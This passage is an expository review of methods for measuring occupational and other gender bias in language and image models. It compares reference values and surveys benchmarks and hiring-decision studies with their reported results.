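An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the science category contained equal numbers of physicists, 20% of them women, and psychologists, 75% of them women, so that women made up 47.5% of the category. If a model used "scientist" to mean a physicist and made 20% of its scientists women, it would seem to under-represent women by 27.5 points, even though 20% is the correct figure for physicists.

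Sometimes several job titles share one figure. WinoBias lists both "accountant" and "auditor" as 61% women because the statistics put them in a single category. The same title can also have different figures in different papers. Managers are 38.5% women in the Winogender paper and 43% in WinoBias, although both numbers come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The years differ (2015 and 2017), and the teams may also have used different categories. A gap of a few points between a model and the workforce figures is too small to interpret unless the job titles and the statistics match closely.

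### Three reference values

Suppose that a model writes 100 stories, each about a person in a certain job, and the person is a woman in 35 of them. Suppose also that women make up 20% of workers in that job, and that people asked to guess this share put it at 30%.

| Reference value | Female share | Model's difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour statistics | 20% | +15 points | Too many women |
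| Human ratings | 30% | +5 points | Slightly more women than people expect |
| An even split | 50% | −15 points | Too few women |

The model's share of women is 35%, which is 15 points above the workforce share and 15 points below parity. If its developer raises the share to 45%, the model moves ten points closer to parity and ten points further from the workforce share. At either level, a headline that it "over-represents women" would be accurate relative to the workforce, and one that it "under-represents women" would be accurate relative to parity.

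The choice of reference value matters most when a model's share lies between the reference values, and less when the result is extreme. *LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024) reports that 1% of the software engineers in stories by Gemini 1.5 Pro were men, compared with 80% in the US labour statistics. Women's share in the stories was therefore 79 percentage points above their share in the labour statistics and 49 points above an even split.

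#### Labour statistics

Comparing a model's results with labour statistics can show whether the model exaggerates real gender gaps in occupations. Rudinger and colleagues report that women were 38.5% of US managers, but only 5.18% of the mentions of "manager" in a large collection of web news were female. The three programs they tested treated no managers as women. Comparing the results only with an even split would show that women were missing, but not how much of the gap already existed in the workplace.

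Some users also need accuracy. A novelist describing a realistic building site in 2026, or a teacher explaining why there are so few female carpenters, would not want half of the carpenters to be women.

The main objection to using the workforce as the benchmark is that discrimination and stereotypes about who is suited to which job have partly shaped it. A model that matches the workforce passes both on to its readers. Bolukbasi and colleagues considered the argument that gender associations in embeddings might contain useful statistics, but recommended erring on the side of neutrality because systems that use the embeddings could amplify the stereotypes.

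Labour statistics also cover only one country and one year. Nearly all the studies here use US figures, although people all over the world use the models. The comparison is also indirect, because the statistics count workers and many of the tests count pronouns. *WinoPron* (2024) criticises the original Winogender analysis for treating "he" and "she" as equivalent to the social gender of workers, and for considering only those two pronouns.

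Gadhia and colleagues use the workforce statistics as a reference point but not as a target for the model. This seems to me a good general rule for such comparisons, because the difference between the model and the workforce is informative even if nobody wants it to be zero.

#### An even split

An even split between men and women can serve as the baseline in any country, and it requires no statistics, so job titles don't have to be matched to statistical categories. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* measures how far results are from an even split. The GPT-3 test does so implicitly, since a score of zero means male and female words are equally likely. An even split also suits prompts that don't state a gender, because nothing in a request for a story about an engineer, for example, favours a man.

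Parity is less convincing as a description of the world. A reader who sees as many female carpenters as male ones might conclude that women face no obstacles in the trade. The calculation also includes only two genders, so even a perfect score leaves out non-binary people.

An even split between women and men makes sense only as a standard for a set of texts, because a single story about one carpenter isn't biased by itself, whichever gender the carpenter is. The same limitation applies to labour statistics, and matching them can make one gender very rare in stories about very unbalanced jobs. In WinoBias, for example, 2% of carpenters are women. A model that matched this figure would write about a female carpenter in one story out of 50, so most users would never see one.

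#### Human ratings

Human ratings measure the stereotype itself, and they can cover nouns without labour statistics, such as "neighbour". Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten US crowd workers per word whether an occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Misersky and colleagues (2014), in *Norms on the Gender Perception of Role Nouns*, asked people to estimate the proportions of women and men in social and occupational groups, in seven languages including English, German and Czech.

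These questions produce different kinds of numbers. If seven of ten people call a job stereotypically female, they agree fairly well that a stereotype exists, but this doesn't mean they expect 70% of the workers to be women. Researchers can compare an estimated proportion directly with a model's female share, but they need to convert a vote count or a rating first.

Garg and colleagues tested whether the crowd workers' ratings or the real proportion of women better explained the gender lean of embeddings for 44 occupations. The ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the embedding scores and the proportion of women for 41%. In a regression with both, only the ratings had a significant effect. This suggests that the embeddings reflected beliefs about who does a job more closely than who actually does it, as Chen and colleagues later found for chatbot stories. But the two measures are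 strongly correlated, and with only 44 occupations the regression can't rule out a smaller separate effect of the proportion of women.

However, human ratings make little sense as a target, because a model that matched them perfectly would repeat every stereotype the raters held. Rudinger and colleagues also warn that human judgements have implicit biases, and that matching them shouldn't be the ultimate goal.

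GenderBench, a collection of gender-bias measures, includes *JobsLum*, a test on which a model does better the less its output follows human gender ratings of jobs. The test prompts a model for character profiles of people in 339 jobs from Kennison and Trofe's list and calculates two main scores. The first is the share of male characters, which is ideally 0.5. The second is the slope of a line relating the characters' gender to the human ratings. The slope is 0 if the characters' gender is unrelated to the ratings and 1 if it follows them fully.

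Ratings also become outdated. Kennison and Trofe published theirs in 2003, and a model that seems free of stereotypes by those ratings may have learned newer stereotypes.

#### When no gender is the right answer

All three reference values assume that the model should choose a gender, but it often shouldn't when the question is about a particular person. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (2024) used WinoBias sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers, and allowed the model to answer "unknown". If a sentence doesn't settle who "she" is, that answer is correct whatever the proportion of women in the two jobs. In a story, though, an author can invent a character's gender without making a mistake.

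For stories, the most useful result to publish is the female share for each occupation, along with the exact occupation title and its statistical category. Readers can then calculate how far each share is from whichever reference value suits their purpose.

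## How are occupation nouns used to test what a model says and decides?

After choosing occupations and a reference value, researchers commonly give the model one of four tasks: working out whom a pronoun refers to, continuing a sentence about someone with a particular job, inventing a character, or choosing between applicants. The same model can look heavily biased on one task and almost neutral on another, so it matters which task a reported bias figure comes from.

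### Whom does "she" refer to?

The oldest of these tests, including Winogender and WinoBias, use sentences with two people and one pronoun. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025) gives a typical Winogender sentence: "The technician told the customer that she could pay with cash." The customer is the one paying, whatever the pronoun. Each sentence has three versions, with "he", "she" and "they". According to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), crowd workers checked that human readers reliably agree on who the pronoun refers to. If a program links "she" to the customer but "he" to the technician, the pronoun must be the cause, because nothing else in the sentence changed.

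WinoBias puts two occupations in each sentence, one from its male list and one from its female list. In "The developer argued with the designer and slapped her in the face", "her" must refer to the designer, which is on the female list. If "her" is changed to "him", the pronoun still refers to the designer, but this goes against the stereotype. A program passes if it is equally accurate on both kinds of sentence. Grammar determines the answer in half of the 3,160 sentences and allows either reading in the other half, as in an example that *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* discusses, "the physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients".

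In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) turned the WinoBias sentences into multiple-choice questions for four open models. They measured accuracy on the clear sentences and what they call selection bias on all sentences. Selection bias is the difference between how often a model picks an occupation when the pronoun is male and how often it does when the pronoun is female. If a model picks "carpenter" in 80% of the sentences with "he" and 50% of those with "she", the selection bias for carpenters is 30 points. They averaged the absolute differences over the 40 occupations so that male and female biases couldn't cancel out.

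These are the results for prompts that included a few solved examples:

| Model | Accuracy, clear sentences that fit the stereotype | Accuracy, clear sentences that go against it | Selection bias, clear sentences | Selection bias, ambiguous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 99.4% | 96.8% | 2.8 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.6% | 94.1% | 5.6 | 45.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 98.9% | 86.3% | 12.8 | 45.5 |
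| Falcon 40B | 90.1% | 74.9% | 15.4 | 38.8 |

(The paper also has figures for prompts without solved examples, but the rows for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B are identical, presumably by mistake.)

Llama 3 70B scores close to the maximum on the clear sentences, but on the ambiguous ones the pronoun still shifts its choices by almost 20 points. Llama 3 8B makes far fewer mistakes than Falcon on the clear sentences but has a larger bias on the ambiguous ones. Getting the clear sentences right shows that a model can follow the grammar, but it may still associate men with carpentry.

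"Ambiguous" is a slight exaggeration. Grammar doesn't settle who was overwhelmed with clients, but common sense suggests the physician, since being overwhelmed is a reason to hire someone. A model that reasons better about such situations will depend less on the pronoun, even if its stereotypes are just as strong. This may partly explain why the largest model did best.

All four models are at least two years old. The strongest current models probably make even fewer mistakes on the clear sentences, so only the ambiguous half of the test would still be informative.

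Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) also used ambiguous sentences. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) describes their study as having 15 sentence patterns, each in four versions that vary the positions of the occupations and the pronouns. An invented example is "The carpenter rang the nurse because she was running late". The other three versions change "she" to "he", swap the carpenter and the nurse, or do both. A model that always picks the first person named would choose each occupation once with "he" and once with "she", and so would show no stereotype. A model that follows the stereotype would choose the carpenter whenever the pronoun is "he" and the nurse whenever it is "she".

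The models leaned disproportionately towards the stereotypical answers. Zhang and colleagues report the study's explanation that models reproduce imbalances in their training data even after training on human feedback. The precaution about word order is important in hiring tests too.

### Which pronoun comes after the job?

A pronoun can also come from the model. If a prompt mentions a friend who is a firefighter and then breaks off, the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" as the next word show which gender the model expects. OccuGender, the benchmark in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, works this way. Its designers set out five requirements for a sound test:

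1. Researchers should write the sentence templates independently of the jobs that go into them.
2. They should decide which jobs count as male or female from data, not from opinion.
3. The model should predict a gender from a job and not the reverse. English has only a few ways to state a gender, but countless ways to say that someone was a soldier, and a score based on one wording misses the others.
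4. The test should cover both direct questions about gender and sentences in which a stereotype only shows in the pronoun.
5. It should allow for answers other than male and female.

The paper faults WinoBias on the second requirement, which seems unfair, since Zhao and colleagues took their occupations from labour statistics too.

#### The causal argument

The requirement about templates is the basis for calling the test causal. Suppose a model gives these probabilities of a woman, in an invented example:

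| | Template that favours "she" | Template that favours "he" |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 90% | 70% |
| carpenter | 50% | 30% |

A researcher who thinks of nurses as women might put "nurse" only in the first template and "carpenter" only in the second. The gap between the jobs would be 60 points (90 − 30). Putting both jobs in both templates gives averages of 80% and 40%, so the jobs account for only 40 points and the templates for the other 20. The researcher's expectations are a confounder, meaning they influence the choice of both job and template.

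In the notation of causal inference, the quantity of interest is

P(gender | do(job)) = Σ P(gender | job, template) × P(template)

where the sum runs over all templates. The "do" means that the researcher sets the job without changing how often each template occurs. The paper's own derivation weights the templates by P(template | job) at this step, which would leave the confounding in. The slip doesn't affect the benchmark, because the two weights are equal when every job appears in every template.

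OccuGender combines 40 jobs with 50 templates. The variety is necessary because a template's wording can strongly affect which gender a model chooses. In early trials, active-voice sentences, such as one where the person "gave me suggestions", often led models to choose "he" regardless of the job.

To score a prompt, the researchers add up the probabilities of the listed expressions in each of three categories, male, female and "diverse", and divide each sum by the total of all three. If "he" has a probability of 30%, "she" 15% and "they" 5%, the result is 60% male, 30% female and 10% diverse. The score ignores all other continuations. The diverse category contains both non-binary answers and "they" for a person whose gender is unknown, so it can't show how often a model refers to a non-binary person.

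#### Results for ten open models

Half the jobs are held mostly by women (89.2% on average) and half mostly by men (94.4%). The researchers tested five models before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training, and each cell shows both percentages.

| Model | Women in female-dominated jobs, direct question | Men in male-dominated jobs, direct question | Women in female-dominated jobs, pronoun | Men in male-dominated jobs, pronoun |
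|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1 → 73.5 | 73.5 → 91.3 | 59.2 → 60.6 | 89.6 → 81.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.4 → 85.3 | 84.4 → 96.2 | 55.3 → 86.2 | 87.0 → 80.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.3 → 85.7 | 97.1 → 86.1 | 64.5 → 81.1 | 87.2 → 88.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 72.4 → 84.1 | 91.2 → 100.0 | 66.4 → 87.2 | 86.5 → 94.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.9 → 80.7 | 98.9 → 88.5 | 64.0 → 75.0 | 94.0 → 73.0 |

Before tuning, both Llama models gave women only about 54% of the probability in jobs where nearly nine in ten workers are women. They gave men a much larger share in jobs held mostly by men. This looks like a fairly weak stereotype combined with a general lean towards men.

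Tuning raised the probability of a woman in female-dominated jobs in nine of the ten comparisons. With the direct question, it also lowered the probability of a woman in male-dominated jobs in all five models, for example from 14.5% to 0.5% in Llama 3 8B. So on direct questions, tuning mostly strengthened the stereotype rather than causing a general shift towards women like the one in the OLMo 3 stories. With pronouns, the probability of a woman in male-dominated jobs rose in two models and fell in three.

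The test isolates the effect of the job title on the prediction, at least for templates like these, but it doesn't show how these associations arose during training. The researchers also tried telling the models not to rely on stereotypes, using six instructions that differed in wording but meant nearly the same thing. Some made Gemma 2 9B noticeably more neutral, while others hardly changed it.

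#### Counting "they" and newer pronouns

Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, let 22 models continue sentences such as "My friend is a doctor" for 80 jobs, 40 dominated by men and 40 by women. They looked for "he", "she", "they" and eight neopronouns, which are recent coinages such as "xe" and "ze". The index combines seven scores, and the one for occupations is

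1 − (1/M) × Σ Σ (share of pronoun g after prompt m − 1/G)²

where M is the number of prompts, G is the number of pronoun groups, and the sums run over all prompts and groups. The ideal is an equal share for every pronoun.

Despite the index's aim, this score leaves out "they" and covers the ten remaining groups. Shan and colleagues explain that most models use "they" so often that it would skew the results, although they also report that it rarely exceeded 10% after an occupation. The score doesn't distinguish between a stereotype and a general preference for one gender. A model that wrote "he" after every job would score 0.1, as would a model that wrote only "she" after "nurse" and only "he" after "carpenter". An even split between "he" and "she" for every job would score 0.6, and a perfect score would require "xe" as often as "she".

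The shares of each pronoun are more informative and include "they". Claude 4 Sonnet used "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%. No model used a neopronoun unless the prompt had already introduced one. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 3 were among those that used "he" and "she" about equally often, which Shan and colleagues regard as progress. However, these shares combine all 80 jobs, so a model could use "he" and "she" equally often overall and still follow the stereotype for every job.

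### Who becomes the main character?

In GenderBench's jobs probe, the prompt comes from a novelist who asks for a profile of a character with a certain job. A program then counts the pronouns in the profile to determine the character's gender. The probe has the two scores described in the last section, the overall share of men and the slope that shows how closely the characters' gender follows human ratings.

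Three invented models show how the two can diverge. The human ratings are in brackets, and the other figures are shares of male characters.

| | Nurse (0% male) | Baker (50% male) | Carpenter (100% male) | Male share overall | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 1 |
| Model B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Model C | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% | 0.6 |

Model A's characters are half women and half men, but their genders always follow the job stereotype. Model B has very few male characters, but the share is the same for every job. Model C has both problems, since most of its characters are women and the only men are carpenters.

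Model C is the closest to real chatbots. Pikuliak (2025), in *GenderBench*, tested 12 models and found that they wrote a disproportionate number of female characters and kept the men mostly to stereotypically male roles. The results published by GenderBench (2025) put both scores on a scale from 0 (least biased) to 1 (most biased). These are five of the twelve:

| Model | Stereotyping | Imbalance between men and women |
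|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.078 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.801 | 0.095 |
| GPT-4o | 0.624 | 0.195 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.571 | 0.202 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.572 | 0.231 |

The most stereotyped model is also the most balanced. Across all twelve models, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.98, so ranking the models by one score almost exactly reverses their ranking by the other. A developer could present either Llama 3.1 8B or Claude 3.5 Haiku as the fairer model by reporting only one score.

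The lower stereotyping scores may largely be a by-product of writing about few men. If a model makes most characters women, the share of men in feminine and neutral jobs is already close to 0% and can't fall much further, so the line has less room to slope. A model that wrote only about women would have a slope of 0. The lower scores therefore don't show that Claude 3.5 Haiku associates men with carpentry less strongly than Llama 3.1 8B does.

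Even the lowest of the 12 stereotyping scores is 0.571, far from the ideal of 0. The probe is closer to ordinary use than a sentence about a technician and a customer, since people ask chatbots to create characters. But it uses only one prompt, and Pikuliak acknowledges that another wording could give higher or lower results.

### Whom does the model want to hire?

The same 12 models seemed almost free of stereotypes when they made hiring decisions. In one of GenderBench's hiring probes, the model writes an email telling an applicant with a male or female name whether the application succeeded. In the other, it ranks several CVs. Scores for occupational stereotyping were at most 0.044. These scores can't be compared directly with those for characters, which use a different scale, but Pikuliak rates most of the hiring results as healthy.

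Other hiring tests have found strong preferences, some for women and some for men.

#### Two neighbours and a job

In *Hire Me or Not?*, Zhang and colleagues had models reach a decision in steps. Each prompt introduces two neighbours, such as Andrew and Shirley, and one of 62 occupations. The model first answers whether each neighbour has 15 skills, abilities and kinds of knowledge the job requires. It then judges whether each one is qualified, and which is more qualified, with "unknown" as a third option. The last question is who had the job, with "both" and "neither" added to the options.

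The prompts give no information about the neighbours except their names. One score, confirmation, is how often the person the model prefers is someone it had called qualified. The other, consistency, is how often the last two answers match. The researchers treat high consistency as a sign of bias, because a neutral model should switch to one of the new neutral options. This is questionable, since a model that answered "unknown" both times would be neutral and completely consistent.

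A third calculation shows whether the model favours women or men. For cases in which the model had called both neighbours unqualified but chose one anyway, it subtracts the rate for men from the rate for women. GPT-3.5 favoured women as politicians (+0.84) and doctors (+0.32), and men as mechanics (−0.62) and pilots (−0.66). GPT-4o-mini favoured women in all 17 occupations with a difference of at least 0.2, including dentist, surgeon and pilot. The differences for Llama 2 70B were mostly below 0.1.

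The models gave neutral answers much more often when they had more neutral options. GPT-4o-mini gave a neutral answer to 9% of the questions about who was more qualified, but to 76% of the questions with two additional neutral options. GPT-3.5 went from almost none to 82%. The wording of the question also changed, so the options may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model that has to name someone will show a preference that it might not express if it could easily decline.

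#### Mr X or Ms X

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave models even less information. For each of 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government portal, they asked six open models which of two equally qualified candidates, Mr X or Ms X, should get an interview. The female callback rate is the number of times a model chose Ms X divided by the number of times it chose either candidate. They then repeated the test with the titles in the opposite order.

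| Model | Female callback rate | With the order reversed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% |

The second column shows that Ministral was responding to the order of the titles and hardly at all to gender, although the first column alone makes it look like the most sexist of the six models. According to the paper's abstract, most models tend to favour men, but three of the six favoured women in the original order, and four did in the reversed order.

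Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also measured how far the models sorted women and men into different jobs. Their dissimilarity index is

D = ½ × Σ |share of all women's callbacks in occupation o − share of all men's callbacks in occupation o|

The index is 0% if women's and men's callbacks are spread over occupations in the same way, and 100% if no occupation has callbacks for both. To compare the models fairly, the researchers shifted each one's decision threshold until half the callbacks went to women. The index then ranged from 21% for Granite and Qwen to 38% for Gemma, which had also favoured women most overall before the shift. Llama 3.1 called back women for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs.

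At the same threshold, the jobs for which Llama 3.1 chose women offered about 9% less pay than those for which it chose men. The difference was nearly 50% for Gemma. Llama 3 was the exception, because the jobs for which it chose women offered higher pay.

A short personality description in the prompt overturned the overall preference. When the prompt told Llama 3.1 to be disagreeable, its female callback rate fell to 11%, and it refused to choose in 64% of cases. When the prompt described an open and curious person, the female callback rate was 95%. A single callback rate does not characterise a model if a few sentences in the prompt can change it that much.

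#### Full CVs with the names swapped

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose the better of two job candidates. Each prompt contained a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a woman's first name and one with a man's. The model then chose again between the same two CVs with the names swapped. The test covered 70 professions, with ten job descriptions for each.

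The models chose the candidate with a woman's name in 56.9% of the comparisons. All 22 models favoured women, and their combined choices favoured women in all 70 professions, although the difference for carpenters was not statistically significant. The preference disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated the labels, which confirms that it came from the names.

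The swap makes it possible to work out what 56.9% means. If a model picks the same CV both times, one win goes to a woman and one to a man. Only pairs in which the model follows the name affect the total. Let w be the share of pairs in which it picks the woman both times and m the share in which it picks the man both times. The female share of wins is then

(1 + w − m) / 2

If the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, the share of pairs in which they picked the woman both times was 13.8 percentage points higher than the share in which they picked the man both times. If no model ever picked the man both times, the models would have chosen the woman because of her name in about one pair in seven, and would have picked the same CV both times in the rest.

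The order of the CVs had a larger effect than gender, since the first CV was chosen 63.5% of the time. This preference doesn't bias the figure for women, because each name appeared once in each position, but it would bias the results of an employer who runs each comparison only once.

Rozado also had the models score each CV separately from 1 to 10. Women's scores were only 0.09 standard deviations higher than men's, and the difference wasn't significant for any individual model.

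#### Why the results conflict

| Test | What the model knows about the candidates | Possible answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | First names, and skills that the model itself assigned to them | One of two people, or "unknown" | Mixed for GPT-3.5, towards women for GPT-4o-mini |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | "Mr" or "Ms" | One of two people | From 18% to 93% women, averaged over both orders |
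| Rozado, pairs | Full CVs and names | One of two people | 57% women |
| Rozado, single CVs | Full CV and name | A score from 1 to 10 | Almost no difference |

A model's gender preferences are more extreme when the prompt gives less information about the candidates. If two candidates are identical except for "Mr" and "Ms", any choice between them has to depend on gender, word order or chance, so a model with only a slight preference for women could choose Ms X nearly every time. With full CVs, differences in experience usually outweigh a slight preference.

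A forced choice also magnifies small differences. A model that would score two candidates 8.01 and 8.00 can pick the first every time, which turns a negligible difference in scores into a 100% selection rate. This probably explains why the same CVs produced a clear preference when judged in pairs but almost none when judged one at a time. In the 2026 PNAS résumé study, models also scored documents one at a time, and the average difference was again close to zero.

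The two studies also used different models and jobs. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested small open models on Indian job advertisements, while Rozado tested 22 models, including several of the leading ones of 2025, on professions from a list that ChatGPT suggested. Gemma 2 9B favoured women in both studies, so some of the conflict may come from which models each study included.

The tests give more consistent results on how preferences differ between jobs than on which gender models prefer overall. Rozado's models chose women more often in professions with more women in the workforce (a correlation of 0.48). Llama 3.1 did the same with the Indian advertisements, and the PNAS study found that women's scores were lowest in the most male-dominated occupations. GPT-4o-mini's preference for female surgeons and pilots is an exception, and GenderBench's hiring probes found almost no such pattern. For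 someone applying for a construction job, this pattern is more of a concern than a model's average over 70 professions.

None of these tests shows what happens to real applicants. Employers choose their own prompts, and few would ask a model to pick between a Mr X and a Ms X with no other information.

### Passing the test and keeping the stereotype

Another of GenderBench's probes uses BBQ, a public set of multiple-choice questions about two people, with an answer such as "undetermined" for cases where the text doesn't settle the matter. GPT-4o's rate of stereotypical answers on this probe was only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its stereotyping score for fictional characters was 0.624.

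A model can pass a test like BBQ or WinoBias without any change in the stories it writes. It may have seen the questions before. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* warns that models may have memorised Winogender, which has been public since 2018 and whose sentences appear in many papers. The model may also have become better at grammar, which is enough for the clear WinoBias sentences. Or it may have learned during post-training that "undetermined" is the safe answer to any question about a man, a woman and a stereotype. That behaviour is useful, but it doesn't carry over when a novelist asks for a character, who needs a name and a pronoun.

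Pikuliak points out that, in post-training, developers usually reward or penalise a model for one response at a time. A rater who sees a single story about a female nurse has no reason to mark it down, because only someone who reads many such stories would notice that all the nurses are women. This would help to explain why post-training left the order of the occupations largely intact in the stories from ten chatbots, even though the total number of women rose.

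Researchers can check for memorisation by writing new sentences with the same structure but different nouns. If a model's score gets much worse, it had probably memorised the old sentences. If the score stays the same, the model has learned something more general about such questions, and researchers can only tell whether this carries over to other tasks by examining its free writing.

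## Which probes look beyond occupations?

Every test in the last section uses occupations. But people also expect different things of women and men in activities and behavior that have no job title, such as looking after a sick parent, mowing the lawn, taking charge of a group or keeping one's temper, and lists of occupation nouns leave out nearly all of these.

Researchers have built other probes from activities, settings, objects, social roles, traits and writing styles. Few of these have a reference value comparable to labour statistics, so someone has to decide which items are stereotyped, and the evidence for that decision varies widely.

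### Chores, hobbies and places

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of everyday situations. It studies models that generate images from written descriptions, using 3,217 prompts about a person of unstated gender. The prompts cover 1,405 activities, 737 settings, 500 objects and 575 occupations.

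Five models drew 200 pictures for each prompt. Another model then labelled the people in the pictures as female, male or unclear. The researchers discarded pictures that showed nobody, nobody of clear gender, or both women and men, which left about 2.3 million of the original 3.2 million. These are some of the female shares, averaged over the five models:

| Kind of prompt | Mostly women | Mostly men |
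|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care 88%, crafts 85%, shopping 83% | Football 2%, car maintenance 8%, computer games 9% |
| Settings | Schools 68%, childcare 60% | Car-related places 7%, industrial workplaces 9% |
| Objects | Underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | Metal objects 21%, vehicles 26% |
| Occupations | Nursing 96%, veterinary jobs 90% | Installers 0%, construction 1% |

Women also did 68% of the laundry and washed 66% of the dishes, but they appeared in only 24% of the pictures about making or worrying about money.

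Occupations produced the most polarised results. Most job prompts produced almost only men, whereas the female share for objects clustered around 40%, with few objects near either extreme. A study that tests only jobs therefore measures these models' strongest gender associations, and its figures would overstate the bias in pictures of people with an object such as a pillow.

The activities in the prompts came from US crowd workers who described what they had recently done, the settings from a database of scenes, and the objects from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. This kept the researchers' own expectations out of the prompts. Nobody labelled the prompts as feminine or masculine in advance. The researchers decided afterwards whether a result was stereotypical by comparing it with research on gender roles, including a 1989 study of who does which household chores.

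The models drew mostly men with musical instruments, which surprised the researchers because people associate some instruments with women. An explanation found after such a result is weaker evidence than a prediction made before it. The results also depend on how the prompts are grouped, since the female share for mowing was 3% in one grouping and 15% in another.

Girrbach and colleagues showed that the models exaggerate real gender differences in occupations, but they lacked comparable statistics to test this for anything else. Researchers could run the same test for many chores using national time-use surveys, which record, for example, who does the laundry and who works in the garden.

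#### Leadership

Leadership is easier to check when it comes with a post. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, three image models each drew 100 pictures of people in four senior hospital posts. These are the percentages of men for two of them:

| Post | DALL-E | Midjourney | Imagen | Real hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 100% | 96% | 68% | 73.2% |
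| Chief nursing officer | 46% | 7% | 38% | 9.4% |

The nursing post is more revealing because it combines a stereotypically feminine field with a position of authority. DALL-E drew nearly five times the real proportion of men. Perhaps the model's association of leadership with men partly offset its association of nursing with women, but testing this would require pictures of ordinary nurses from the same model.

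### Neighbours, friends and colleagues

No employer keeps records for role nouns such as "neighbour" and "friend". Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, collected the top 100 Google images for each of the 3,495 social categories in WordNet, which include both occupations and such roles. Three crowd workers judged the gender of each face. A category scores −1 if all its faces are female, 0 for an even split and +1 if all are male.

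For text, the researchers used word embeddings trained on Google News and measured whether each noun was closer to words such as "woman" or to words such as "man". They could do this for 2,986 categories. The image and text scores correlated at 0.5, but the images leaned further towards men, averaging 0.14 (about 57% male faces) against 0.03 for text.

The researchers rescaled the text scores, however, so that the most female category scored −1 and the most male +1. If the original scores had run from −0.3 to 0.2, a category exactly halfway between the female and male words would have ended up at +0.2 rather than 0. A text score of zero therefore doesn't mean that half the people in the news were women. The difference between images and text is still fairly secure, because Guilbeault and colleagues report that their results held with other ways of scaling.

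They also have better evidence about stereotypes than most of these studies. For every category, 20 US crowd workers used a slider to show which gender they most expected. Compared with these ratings, text understated the male lean by 0.084 on average and images overstated it by 0.025.

For the 685 occupations with matching US labour statistics, the average gender lean was 0.15 in images, 0.08 in the workforce and 0 in text. Female and male leans cancel out in this average, so comparing it with the average for all categories doesn't show whether "neighbour" is less gendered than a typical job. An accompanying experiment covered only occupations, with 423 people rating jobs after looking them up in Google Images or Google News, or after looking up unrelated things such as apples. Those who had seen images gave ratings that were 0.06 more gendered on the same scale. Reading news text made no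 detectable difference.

#### Age as well as gender

Roles can also differ by gender in ways that a female share does not measure. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) measured how strongly GPT-2 Large associated each of the 3,495 categories with men and with old age. The correlation between the two associations was 0.87. "Intern" and "secretary" were at the young and female end, and "chairman of the board" was at the old and male end. Eight other language models showed the same pattern.

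Age has a clear reference value, at least for work. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, so the association between gender and age either overstates a difference or reflects one that does not exist.

In the *Nature* study of ChatGPT résumés mentioned in an earlier section, ChatGPT wrote 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. It made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger on average than those with men's names, and gave them 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. Compared with applicants on résumés generated without a name, the women were younger and the men were older, so neither gender was simply the default.

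### Objects and actions in a sentence

A sentence about someone at work usually also contains an action and an object, which may have their own gender associations. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* tries to measure these separately. Its dataset, GenderLexicon, has 837 sentences such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by". Each can end in "him", "her" or "them", which makes 2,511 versions. ChatGPT wrote the sentences, and three people corrected them and marked the occupation, object and action. In a second set, "someone" replaces the occupation.

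The score starts with the probability that a language model gives to a pronoun g, then adjusts it for one word c in the sentence:

score(g) = P(g | the sentence so far)^(1 − sim(g, c))

Here sim(g, c) is the cosine similarity between the pronoun and the word in a word embedding. Because P is less than 1, a smaller exponent gives a higher score. The closer "recipe" is to "her" in the embedding, the more the score for "her" rises.

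Suppose "him" and "her" each have a probability of 10%, and "recipe" has a similarity of 0.1 to "him" and 0.2 to "her". The scores are 0.1^0.9 = 0.126 and 0.1^0.8 = 0.158, so "her" has 56% of the total score.

The paper concludes that objects lean female and actions lean male. These are the male shares for GPT-2 XL with five different embeddings:

| Embedding | Objects | Actions | Objects, with "someone" | Actions, with "someone" |
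|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 47% | 46% | 37% | 29% |
| GloVe | 47% | 55% | 33% | 44% |
| fastText | 36% | 51% | 17% | 38% |
| GN-GloVe | 45% | 53% | 30% | 43% |
| DD-GloVe | 45% | 48% | 30% | 38% |

Objects lean female with all five embeddings. Actions lean male with only three, and never by more than five points.

#### Does the score separate the three sources?

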